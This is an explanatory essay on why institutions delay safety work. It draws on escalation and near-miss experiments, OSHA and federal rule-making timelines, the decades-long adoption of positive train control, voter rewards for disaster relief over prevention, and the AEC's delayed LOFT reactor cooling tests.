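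Later attempts have also had mixed results. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues in 2021 and a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from an experiment whose plan the researchers registered in advance. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without either.

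Escalation therefore looks smaller and less reliable than Staw originally found. The gap in the radar-plane experiment was much larger. It remained large when Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, so that students were judging someone else's investment. In that version, 37 of 58 would finish the plane, and 2 of 37 would start it. An outside reviewer might thus be somewhat less inclined than the programme's head to finish a bad project, but might still want to finish it.

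Armstrong and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the escalation experiments. Students knew each division's past sales and earnings but not what another dollar would earn there, so they could justify funding either one. Staw showed that bad news changed people's decisions, but he didn't show that those decisions were wrong. In the product-design experiment, 61% of participants said they would have liked more information. Armstrong and colleagues also cite studies in which escalation faded as bad news continued. If that holds outside the laboratory, escalation might explain why an office ignores the first alarming report, but it would not explain well why the office keeps ignoring later ones.

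### Judging a lucky escape

A near miss reveals a hazard but ends well, and people may remember mainly the ending. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure.

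Dillon and Tinsley explain in their *Management Insights* summary (2008) that the decisions behind the near miss and the failure were the same, so the two managers differed only in luck. Participants still thought the lucky one deserved promotion more. An organisation that judges managers this way gives them little reason to spend money on protection, because they aren't penalised for skipping it until a failure occurs. The organisation also misses a chance to collect data on the hazard.

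In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley examined what people do after a near miss. Participants ran a simulated operation day by day, using estimates of possible wheel damage. Everyone saw data on past failures, but only some were given an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it felt safer and were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a coastguard officer thinks that either 1% or 20% of battery fires kill someone, and considers the two equally likely. She would then put the chance of a death in any one fire at 10.5%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities with new evidence, her estimate should fall to about 9.5% after one fire without a death, and to about 3% after ten. A long run of fires without deaths is therefore good evidence that the danger is low, but a single escape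 justifies only a slight change in her estimate.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were reasoning in this way, but concluded instead that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If this happens in a real office, officials could accept the safety engineers' figures in full and still see no urgency, and more statistics would not help much. Repeated near misses could also contribute to the gradual drift towards danger that Rasmussen described.

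The effect of a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Its title indicates that a near miss can also make people more careful. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) found that suitable messages from an organisation led students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically.

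### From one person to a committee

These experiments are good evidence of tendencies in individual judgement, but much weaker evidence of how institutions decide. The students in the questionnaires made one choice, alone, about an imaginary company, and would not have to explain it to a minister. NASA staff were closer to the real setting, but the manager they rated was fictional. In a real programme, engineers, finance officials and legislators argue for months about money that some of them stand to lose. A finance official with no stake in the original design might correct the programme head's mistake, while a committee that had approved the design together might reinforce it, and experiments on individuals cannot show which is more common.

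In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested advice from the escalation literature in a functioning organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one. For the coastguard, that would mean taking the decision on the fire barrier away from whoever chose the battery compartment. According to Armstrong and colleagues, however, the same three researchers found no escalation when staff of a single organisation decided on selling expenses, possibly because the decision was familiar. Boat procurement officers are also used to the decisions they make, so they too may escalate less than students do.

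The most realistic evidence on near misses comes from NASA's records of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that the agency recognised near misses better when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and of safety. The study was observational, and leaders may have talked more about safety when staff were already worried. But the finding agrees with the experiment on organisational messages, which makes an effect of leadership more plausible.

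### When finishing is rational

A programme office can also reply that continuing was the right choice, because stopping a programme often brings new costs. Suppose ten patrol boats remain to be built, at a cost of $100 million, and the coastguard now thinks they will be worth only $80 million. If it can cancel for free, it should stop, because finishing would lose $20 million. But if the contract obliges it to pay the yard $30 million for cancelling, finishing is better by $10 million. What it paid for the first thirty boats is irrelevant in either case. A reputation for abandoning contracts could also make finishing the better choice, if yards charged the coastguard more in future.

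A manager may also persist with a project to protect her own reputation. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, which can be rational for her but irrational for the firm. If she already understands sunk costs, training her in economics would not help, but changing how the coastguard judges her might.

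The reply applies only partly to safety. A cancellation fee is a reason to finish the boats, but not to skip the burn test, unless the coastguard would also have to pay for the six-week delay. An investigator can check the contract for both charges. The manager's fear for her reputation does give her a reason to skip the test, because a bad result would show that her earlier choice was a poor one.

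Officials' public statements may not show which explanation is right. Arkes and Blumer quote a sunk-cost argument from Senator Denton, who said in 1981 that ending a waterway project after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". But they accept that he may have had other motives and chosen the argument because he expected it to persuade.

Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer treat this as a plan to exploit other people's faulty reasoning. But once enough of the plant was standing, the plan would work equally well on officials who ignored past spending, like the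 bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

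## Statistics on slow safety rules and unrewarded prevention

Researchers have counted large numbers of cases to study how long institutions take to act on a hazard and whether elected leaders gain anything by preventing one, which experiments on individuals can't show. Much of this work concerns American regulators, because US agencies usually publish their proposed and final rules with dates. Unlike the coastguard, a regulator writes rules for other people's programmes and doesn't pay for the protection itself, so pressure to spare a programme comes mainly from outside, through companies, courts and politicians.

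### How long workplace safety standards took

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) traced 58 standards issued between 1981 and 2010 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards for most American employers. These standards, all of which OSHA classed as significant, took an average of 93 months, or almost eight years. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took about 19 years. More than half of the average wait came before OSHA published a proposal, and the other 39 months came afterwards. The auditors counted from when OSHA first announced work on a standard, so the totals exclude any earlier years in which people knew of the hazard.

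Officials and outside experts mostly blamed procedure, the courts and changing priorities for OSHA's delays. Before proposing a standard, OSHA must work out whether each affected industry can install the protection and afford it. Its staff often have to visit workplaces to find out, and employers can turn them away. Getting approval to survey an industry takes at least a year. Judges also require stronger evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. In 1992 an appeals court struck down its limits on 428 air contaminants because the agency had not shown that each contaminant posed a significant risk.

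OSHA's priorities can change when a new head arrives, about every three years. In the late 1990s the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to a rule on strain injuries, when a typical standard gets about five. It finished the rule a year after proposing it, but several other standards lost attention. Congress then cancelled the rule.

These are mostly claims that OSHA lacked the means to go faster, and they come from participants who had an interest in blaming others. A comparison with the Mine Safety and Health Administration partly supports the point about courts. Both agencies can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once. OSHA issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down at least part of five. It issued no more in the period GAO reviewed. The mining agency, which faces a more lenient test in court, issued five from 1987 onwards, and nobody challenged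 them. But it regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so it may simply have had better evidence.

The dates fit the complaint about procedure less well. The average time to complete a standard rose from 70 months for those finished in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. If the extra steps were the main cause of delay, the average should have kept rising, because Congress and presidents added most of them from 1980 onwards and were still adding them in 1996 and 2000.

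Three construction standards in GAO's list are even harder to explain by procedure. OSHA's rules on stairways and ladders, fall protection, and scaffolds all have the same starting date in July 1977, and OSHA proposed all three on the same day in November 1986. It finished the rule on stairways and ladders in 1990, the one on fall protection in 1994 and the one on scaffolds in 1996. Something specific to each rule must have caused the difference, but the auditors could not find out what. Revae Moran, who directed the GAO review, said in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that nobody had documented the reasons, and that 19 years for a scaffold standard "doesn't necessarily make sense". EHS Today's *GAO Chief* quotes a similar admission about other standards.

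The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, responded to GAO's findings by blaming 30 years of attacks on OSHA from business, conservative think tanks and members of Congress. That may be right, but the time taken to issue the rules is equally consistent with the officials' explanation.

### Whether procedure has slowed rule-making in general

Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the idea that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many procedural burdens that agencies can no longer make rules in reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules that the US Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

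The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it finished about 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% in the earlier period. But it became slower. Up to 1975 it finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and afterwards only about 40%. Finishing 90% of its rules took roughly one year in the earlier period and two years in the later one. Yackee and Yackee did not think this showed a serious problem, since fewer than 1% of the rules took five years or more. The department was also explaining itself better. The average final rule from the National Park Service, one of its agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer the public's comments.

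Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study missed most of the delay because it measured time only from the proposal. He cited research on 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, which took four years on average before the proposal and a year and a half after it. He also objected that most of Interior's rules were routine. In his view, ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes. He admitted that nobody had measured those rules systematically.

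Pierce's first objection is sound, and OSHA's record supports it. But he then assumes that Interior's rules needed as much preparation as the environmental rules, and so suggests that most of them really took six to eight years. That assumption is hard to reconcile with his other objection, because a routine rule should need much less preparation. Both sides could be right if ordinary rules move quickly and expensive, disputed ones move slowly. Many safety requirements that threaten a funded programme would be among the slow ones.

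Wider studies have also found little sign that rule-making is generally paralysed. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found evidence that states issue numerous rules despite similar constraints. Such a survey is weaker evidence about speed than recorded dates, because agency leaders may be reluctant to call their own agencies slow.

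### What a list of late rules leaves out

Critics of slow regulation usually argue from examples. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years under White House review, but warns that such anecdotes give a misleading picture of the system as a whole. Critics pick these rules because they were late, so the examples can't show how common delays are.

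Suppose that over 20 years the coastguard considers 100 safety rules. It adopts 50 after one year each and 20 after ten years each, and it drops the other 30 because tests show that the protection doesn't work. A critic who looks only for late rules will report an average delay of ten years, but the average for all 70 adopted rules is about three and a half years. Neither figure includes the 30 dropped proposals, although dropping them may have been the most useful thing the coastguard did. Rushing every proposal into force would have prevented the long delays but also introduced 30 useless rules.

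Selection can also make an agency look faster than it is. GAO's 93-month average covers only finished standards. It leaves out OSHA's standards for silica dust and beryllium, which had been in progress since 1997 and 2000 and were still unfinished when GAO reported in 2012. Yackee and Yackee left withdrawn proposals out of their measure of delay because agencies often didn't record when they abandoned them. They also couldn't count rules that officials never proposed because they expected opposition.

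Even a complete list would not show why each rule was late. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that White House reviewers may appear to have caused a delay when the actual cause is uncertainty about policy or a dispute within the agency. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare rules that went through review with rules that didn't. An earlier study by Kerwin and Furlong of 150 environmental rules found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

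To test whether agencies protect funded programmes, researchers could similarly compare rules that would cost a programme a lot with cheaper rules that were equally difficult to write. But none of these studies recorded what each rule would cost existing programmes, and difficulty is hard to judge. Experts told GAO that health standards were harder to issue than safety standards, yet OSHA took about six years to issue health standards and eight and a half to issue safety standards.

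### Deadlines set by law

One explanation for that result is that legislators and judges had set deadlines for 6 of the 23 health standards but only 3 of the 35 safety standards. The nine standards with deadlines took 55 months on average. GAO's figures imply an average of about 100 months for the other 49.

The gap is large, but deadlines may not account for all of it. Congress excused OSHA from some usual procedures for at least three of the nine. If those three took two years each, the other six would have averaged about 70 months, still well below 100. Congress may also prefer to set deadlines for rules that are nearly ready or widely supported. In 2000 it gave OSHA six months to revise its standard on infections from blood, to protect health workers from needle injuries. OSHA met the deadline, but it had already started work and did not have to ask for public comment.

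A deadline also needs somebody to enforce it. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the Interior Department, has a year to decide on certain proposals to protect endangered species, unless it gets an extension. Yackee and Yackee found that it finished slightly under 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. They could not tell which rules had the deadline, but they suggested that missing it might have few consequences for the agency, or that the deadline might be too hard to meet.

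Deadlines can also delay other work. Mine safety officials told GAO that a legal deadline made their priorities clear but sometimes forced them to set other issues aside. Environmental officials welcomed a law that specified which air pollutants to regulate and by when, but court-imposed deadlines made it harder for them to follow their own plans. A deadline can therefore speed up a rule on one hazard by delaying a rule on another, and a study of only the rules with deadlines would miss that delay.

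### Automatic train protection in the United States

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. The United States took half a century to adopt it, and Congress postponed the legal deadline for doing so.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1969 | Two commuter trains collide near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. |
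| 1970 | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommends automatic train control. |
| 1990 | The board puts the idea on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. |
| September 2008 | A commuter train passes a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hits a freight train. Twenty-five people die. |
| October 2008 | Congress requires the system on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals, by the end of 2015. |
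| May 2015 | An Amtrak train derails on a curve in Philadelphia, killing eight people. |
| October 2015 | Congress moves the deadline to the end of 2018, and allows up to two more years for railways that meet certain conditions. |
| December 2018 | Most of the railways still need the extra time. |
| December 2020 | The Federal Railroad Administration announces that the system is working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of route that require it. |

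The first 38 years of this delay can reasonably be defended on cost. In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost between about $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. On those figures, each dollar of safety benefit would cost about $20. The accident board counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, with over 300 deaths. Even at $10 million a life, those deaths amount to about $3 billion over half a century. Injuries and damage would add to that, as would a bad collision involving toxic chemicals in a city, a risk that is hard to estimate from past accidents. Supporters also expected the system to help railways run more trains on the same track, but the railways disputed this.

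After 2008 the argument about cost mattered less, because Congress had made the decision. The railways then said they lacked the means to comply. They had too few suppliers and trained engineers, had trouble getting radio frequencies, and in 2013 had to stop putting up thousands of antenna poles while federal officials decided how to protect tribal and historic sites. According to their trade association, freight railways had spent more than $5 billion on the system by 2015, which makes it hard to dismiss these reasons as pretexts.

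Congress was also like the lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, whose threat to stop a project is not believable. In autumn 2015 several large railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals if the deadline stayed. Enforcing the law would have closed much of the network, so Congress extended the deadline. Even so, the railways finished the system 12 years after the mandate, after largely going without it for the previous 38 years. The mandate almost certainly got the system built sooner, whether or not it was worth the money.

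### Whether voters reward prevention

Congress acted on train control a month after 25 people died at Chatsworth. If voters mainly reward politicians for responding to disasters, elected leaders have a reason to count only part of the harm that prevention would avoid, as the agency in the earlier example did when it counted a third. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters do this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using American data on floods, storms, fires and other natural disasters.

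They compared the vote for the president's party in about 3,100 counties, at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal spending in each county over the three years before. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. In simplified form, their main equation is:

*vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁(damage) + β₂(relief) + β₃(preparedness) + β₄(previous vote share)*

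The county effect controls for lasting features of a place, such as a loyal Republican majority or a coastline exposed to hurricanes, and the year effect controls for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The analysis therefore compares each county with itself at other elections. It tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when relief before the election was unusually high.

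An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. The margin of error around Healy and Malhotra's estimate suggests that a similar increase in preparedness spending would have won at most about 0.1 points. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This may help to explain why they ignored preparedness spending, only 0.4% of which went to individuals.

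The comparison has a weakness, because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Healy and Malhotra found that counties which had supported the president's party at the last election received more relief. They allowed for that earlier support, but officials might also have steered money towards places where they saw support rising. Some of the apparent reward for relief would then come from how officials chose the counties. Healy and Malhotra found no such favouritism in preparedness spending, so this problem is less likely to explain why that spending won no votes.

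Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. Spending 1% more over two presidential terms was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending came to $6.7 million, which gives a saving of about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one term, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later terms. Assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, the total saving was about $15 for each dollar spent.

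The $15 estimate is uncertain, though many people quote it without saying so. With its margin of error, the 0.105% ranges from about 0.023% to 0.187%, which would put the saving in a single term anywhere from $1.60 to $13 per dollar. Counties also tend to receive protection after a disaster, when damage usually falls anyway. When Healy and Malhotra allowed for earlier damage, their estimate of the effect fell by about a fifth. They also note that $15 is an average for past projects. If the government had already paid for the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less.

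Even a return of a few dollars on each dollar spent on preparedness would make the government's priorities hard to defend. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra's results show that presidents had little to gain at the polls from changing this, but not that any president underfunded preparedness for that reason. Their interviews with federal emergency officials suggested that the agency had also shifted its attention towards relief because critics, after a major earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992, had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims.

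Voters sometimes support prevention when a disaster is fresh in their minds. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood protection, including many who lived far from the rivers. This support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked levee and pump repairs among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, although the narrower question may explain part of the fall.

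## What archives show about reactor cooling tests and nuclear weapon safety

Dates and budgets can show that an institution was slow, and internal letters and minutes sometimes show what its officials told one another while they waited. Historians and journalists have used such papers to reconstruct two American disputes from the Cold War, one about testing the emergency cooling of nuclear power plants and the other about fitting safety devices to older nuclear weapons. In both, specialists inside the institution pressed for years for safety work that competed with newer technology.

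### What emergency cooling has to do

Most American nuclear power plants use water to carry heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe broke, the water would rush out and turn to steam. The chain reaction would stop, because it depends on liquid water, but radioactive material in the fuel would keep giving off heat. This heat is a small percentage of the reactor's full output, but it can melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system therefore has to spray or flood the core with fresh water before the fuel's metal cladding fails.

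The cladding is a zirconium alloy, and it can fail well below its melting point. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which produces more heat, gives off hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Swollen cladding can block the flow of water. If the cladding shatters, the core may collapse into a mass that water can't cool.

Until the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants, relied on a strong containment building to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing from the AEC in 1975. The NRC's *Accident Prevention*, a chapter of J. Samuel Walker's history of nuclear regulation, describes how the AEC lost confidence in containment after manufacturers began to design much larger reactors. In 1967 a task force reported that a melted core might breach the containment. It also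 concluded that plants could rely on their emergency cooling systems, but the evidence came from small laboratory experiments, and nobody had tested a whole system in a realistic accident.

### A test reactor with a changing purpose

The AEC already had plans for such a test. In 1963 Congress authorised $17.6 million for the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) at the AEC's testing station in Idaho. The reactor would produce 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a large commercial plant. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*, the operators meant to break an 18-inch pipe, withhold the emergency water, let the core melt and measure how much radioactive material escaped.

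Besides improving safety, the tests were meant to reduce costs. GAO's *Cost, Schedule, And Design Aspects Of Selected Atomic Energy Commission Construction Projects* (1971) explains that officials thought ignorance about such accidents was making reactor rules needlessly expensive. Good data might have let them relax some requirements.

| When the AEC or its contractor made the forecast | When they expected to run nuclear tests |
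|---|---|
| Original plan | Winter 1968 |
| 1967 | From May 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual date of the first nuclear loss-of-coolant test | December 1978 |

Ordinary engineering trouble caused some of the early delay. Problems with the preliminary design delayed the start of construction by about nine months. The builders then found a bed of lava rock under the site of the containment vessel, and solving the resulting design problems took about 18 months. In 1965 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, had to change the fuel cladding from stainless steel to a zirconium alloy because commercial reactors were making the same change.

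The largest redesign came in May 1967, when Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's reactor development division, dropped the meltdown test and told the contractor to test emergency cooling instead. The regulators agreed that this was necessary, since their confidence in the plants now depended on emergency cooling. But the change required an almost complete redesign, which virtually halted construction for two years.

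Shaw also imposed strict quality standards on the test reactor. He had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and shared his belief in preventing accidents through excellent engineering. Phillips objected in June 1968 that LOFT was not a commercial plant and that the standards would cause major delays for little benefit. Shaw replied that poor equipment could spoil the results. Both concerns were reasonable, because a pump failure could make a test impossible to interpret, while delays could stop the reactor from being finished and tested at all. Some suppliers refused to bid for parts under the new standards. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium* reports that the engineers eventually took main coolant pumps and valves from the *Savannah*, a retired nuclear merchant ship.

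Most construction work at the site stopped from May 1968 to October 1970. The AEC told GAO that Phillips had submitted unacceptable design documents. Shaw wrote in July 1968 that the company's management was getting worse, though Phillips denied that it had serious problems. Scientists in Idaho thought that Shaw had caused much of the delay himself and was blaming Phillips unfairly. The AEC replaced Phillips as the lead contractor in June 1969, but most construction did not resume for another 16 months. The company's failings therefore probably explain only part of the delay, although its successor did have to repair the designs.

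### What the advisers wanted

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, repeatedly asked for more safety research. In *Reactor Safety Research* (1969), a letter to AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg, the committee warned that funding for the next two budget years would fall well below the agency's own estimates of what it needed. Many studies had slowed down, ended or never begun.

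The committee, however, gave arguments both for and against finishing LOFT in its letter. Emergency cooling mattered so much that a test of a whole accident might be worth the cost, and only such a test could reveal unexpected interactions. But nobody had identified a licensing decision that LOFT would settle, and manufacturers said they would still depend mainly on calculations. The contractor's staff also admitted that LOFT was poorly suited to studying the greatest uncertainty, which was how emergency water would spread through the core. A majority of the committee concluded that the AEC should not go ahead with LOFT if it crowded out other important safety research.

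Industry's position was also mixed. Reactor manufacturers complained that the AEC was studying accidents that would almost certainly never happen, and in November 1969 some doubted that LOFT would produce results in time to be useful. Yet two months earlier, representatives of the utilities and the nuclear industry's trade association had told the advisers that they wanted the LOFT tests as soon as possible. They hoped the results would help win acceptance for plants in cities.

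### Whether Shaw moved the money

Shaw's division ran both safety research and the programme for the fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. His critics accused him of taking money from LOFT for the breeder. Seaborg called the breeder a national priority, and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted faster progress on it.

Budget records support part of the accusation. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. According to the NRC history, Shaw chose to cut this research and spend more on breeder safety, although he knew important questions about water-cooled reactors remained open. The AEC had to suspend or end some tests, and its contractor in Idaho laid off researchers.

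Breeder safety research cannot account for the whole cut of about $7 million in research on water-cooled reactors, because it cost only $5.2 million in the 1969 budget year. The White House budget office was also looking for savings as the costs of the Vietnam War and new social programmes rose. In 1967 the Johnson administration told agencies to cut spending from existing funds by 10%. The budget office asked the AEC why safety research should keep growing when the agency was already licensing plants it judged safe, and refused the large increases the AEC wanted.

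The evidence that Shaw took money from LOFT itself is weaker. LOFT's allocation rose gradually during these years. By June 1970 its estimated construction cost had doubled to $35 million, and GAO found that the AEC had covered the increase with further appropriations and savings on other projects. Idaho National Laboratory reports that officials sometimes held back money that Congress had approved, but it says only that "some people thought" the money went to the breeder. *Seventies*, an unsigned web history, states the transfer as fact and also mentions allegations in *Science* magazine that Shaw's division "bootlegged" money for the breeder. Someone in Idaho who saw colleagues lose their jobs while the breeder budget grew could easily have believed that LOFT's money was going there without seeing the accounts.

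LOFT also competed with other safety research for money. In a letter to GAO, William Kerr, the advisory committee's chairman, blamed LOFT's large and growing cost for gaps in several other areas of safety research (Kerr, 1975). By then the project had cost more than $155 million. Taking money from LOFT might therefore have helped other safety work, if the money had gone there.

Shaw was also carrying out his superiors' policy. The commissioners supported how he divided the research budget. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and often disagreed with Shaw, recalled in an interview quoted in Barton's *Milton Shaw* that Shaw had "a single-minded commitment to do what he was told to do". *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) puts more of the blame on Shaw, but accepts that he probably had the approval of Seaborg and most of the commissioners.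 LOFT construction resumed while Shaw was still in charge, although Rofer, a chemist who had worked at Los Alamos, claims that he shut down research on loss-of-coolant accidents.

Comparing delays across Shaw's division gives his critics some further support. By 1970 LOFT was about six years late, and another safety test reactor was about four years late. The Fast Flux Test Facility, which resembled a breeder plant, was only about one year late. But Congress had authorised it three years after LOFT, which left it less time to fall behind, and it also had management problems.

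Budget cuts therefore contributed to LOFT's delay but were probably not the main cause. The lava rock, the new purpose, the quality standards and the poor management would have delayed the reactor for years even with a full budget. The cuts more clearly harmed the smaller experiments, which were cheaper and could have produced results sooner.

### Why the regulators could not order a test

The AEC's regulatory staff needed the results to judge applications for new plants, but they had no research budget. They could ask Shaw's division for a study, but he could ignore them, as he did when they asked for research into reactors that could withstand a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed. Sometimes they could not find out what a project would cost or when it would finish. According to the NRC history, stronger protests would have been futile, because only the commissioners could have overruled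 Shaw and they agreed with him.

The regulators had the power to delay licences, but they did not think the open questions justified this because they believed the plants' designs were basically sound. Congress was also pressing them to issue licences faster. In *Transmittal of Conference Report*, Shaw (1969) forwarded the record of a meeting at which he had said that regulators should consider limiting how plants operated if vital safety data was missing. David Okrent of the advisory committee and Saul Levine of the regulatory staff pointed out that reasonable limits were hard to set without the data. Shaw's suggestion would have worked only if the regulators had been willing to choose very cautious limits and defend them against the industry.

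The neglect of meltdown research is a clearer case of refusing to test than the delays to LOFT. The advisory committee first asked for a vigorous programme in October 1966 and repeated the request many times. In 1975 Kerr still found a "nearly complete absence" of such research for water-cooled reactors. The NRC was then planning a new programme, with $500,000 for its first year. That was about 2% of the AEC's annual spending on safety research for these reactors around 1970, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why so little happened for nine years.

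Shaw refused on technical grounds. He thought that good engineering could prevent a meltdown and that studying one in detail would waste money. The 1967 task force had also recommended only a small effort on designs that could survive a meltdown, at least until researchers knew more. But his division left in place a doubt that a modest sum might have reduced, like the agency in the earlier model that refuses a cheap test. The argument continued after he left. GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) collects five consultants' answers to questions from a Senate committee, including one about why LOFT should not be a meltdown experiment.

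### The water that missed the core

While work on LOFT was stalled, researchers in Idaho used a much smaller apparatus called Semiscale, which heated a model core with electricity. In four tests in November and December 1970, they let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

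The test apparatus differed from a real plant in important ways. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It also had only one loop of coolant piping, while commercial plants had two to four. The single loop made it easier for the water to escape without passing through the core. The tests showed that the methods for predicting how emergency cooling would perform could be badly wrong, but because of these differences they did not show that it would fail in a real plant.

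Experiments at Oak Ridge raised further doubts. Manufacturers had claimed that cladding would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. The Oak Ridge researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that cladding might swell by more than 100%, compared with a maximum of 60% in the industry's experiments.

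Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, set up a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering, and asked for a report within a month. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers who supported LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs without more funding. The contractor had also taken the Semiscale apparatus apart to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

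The AEC first tried to keep the results private and did not report them even to its congressional committee. Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and in May 1971 *The Washington Post* published the story. Seaborg then called the budget office, an unprecedented step, to ask it to restore research money it had cut. The office offered $2 million, although George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, thought the AEC needed $30 million or $40 million more.

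### A quick rule and a long hearing

On 19 June 1971, about four months after the report on the Semiscale tests, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. The criteria limited the cladding temperature after a pipe break to 2,300°F and allowed no more than 1% of the cladding to react with water or steam. Designers had to assume that emergency water would miss the core during the first phase of the accident. Some plants would have to reduce their peak power, by 7% or 8% at Turkey Point in Florida and by 2% at Indian Point in New York. Older plants had until July 1974 to improve their systems.

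The AEC acted before Hanauer's final report was ready. It had more than 50 plant applications under review, and the licensing boards were about to meet. Congressional hearings on licensing were to open three days later, and President Nixon had just announced his support for the breeder. The NRC history concludes that the reasons for haste were mainly political. Before 1971, open questions about emergency cooling had not stopped the AEC from issuing licences. Once they threatened to, issuing a safety requirement became the quickest way to protect the nuclear programme, and the AEC did so within months, after letting LOFT drift for years.

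The criteria did not settle the dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called them vague and argued that the 2,300°F limit for cladding was too high. Researchers at Oak Ridge privately shared some of these doubts. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the second reactor at Indian Point said it did not have enough information to grant one. The AEC then opened a hearing to settle the rules for all plants. According to *Seventies*, the hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In December 1973 the AEC issued the final rule, which lowered the cladding limit to 2,200°F and kept much of the interim approach.

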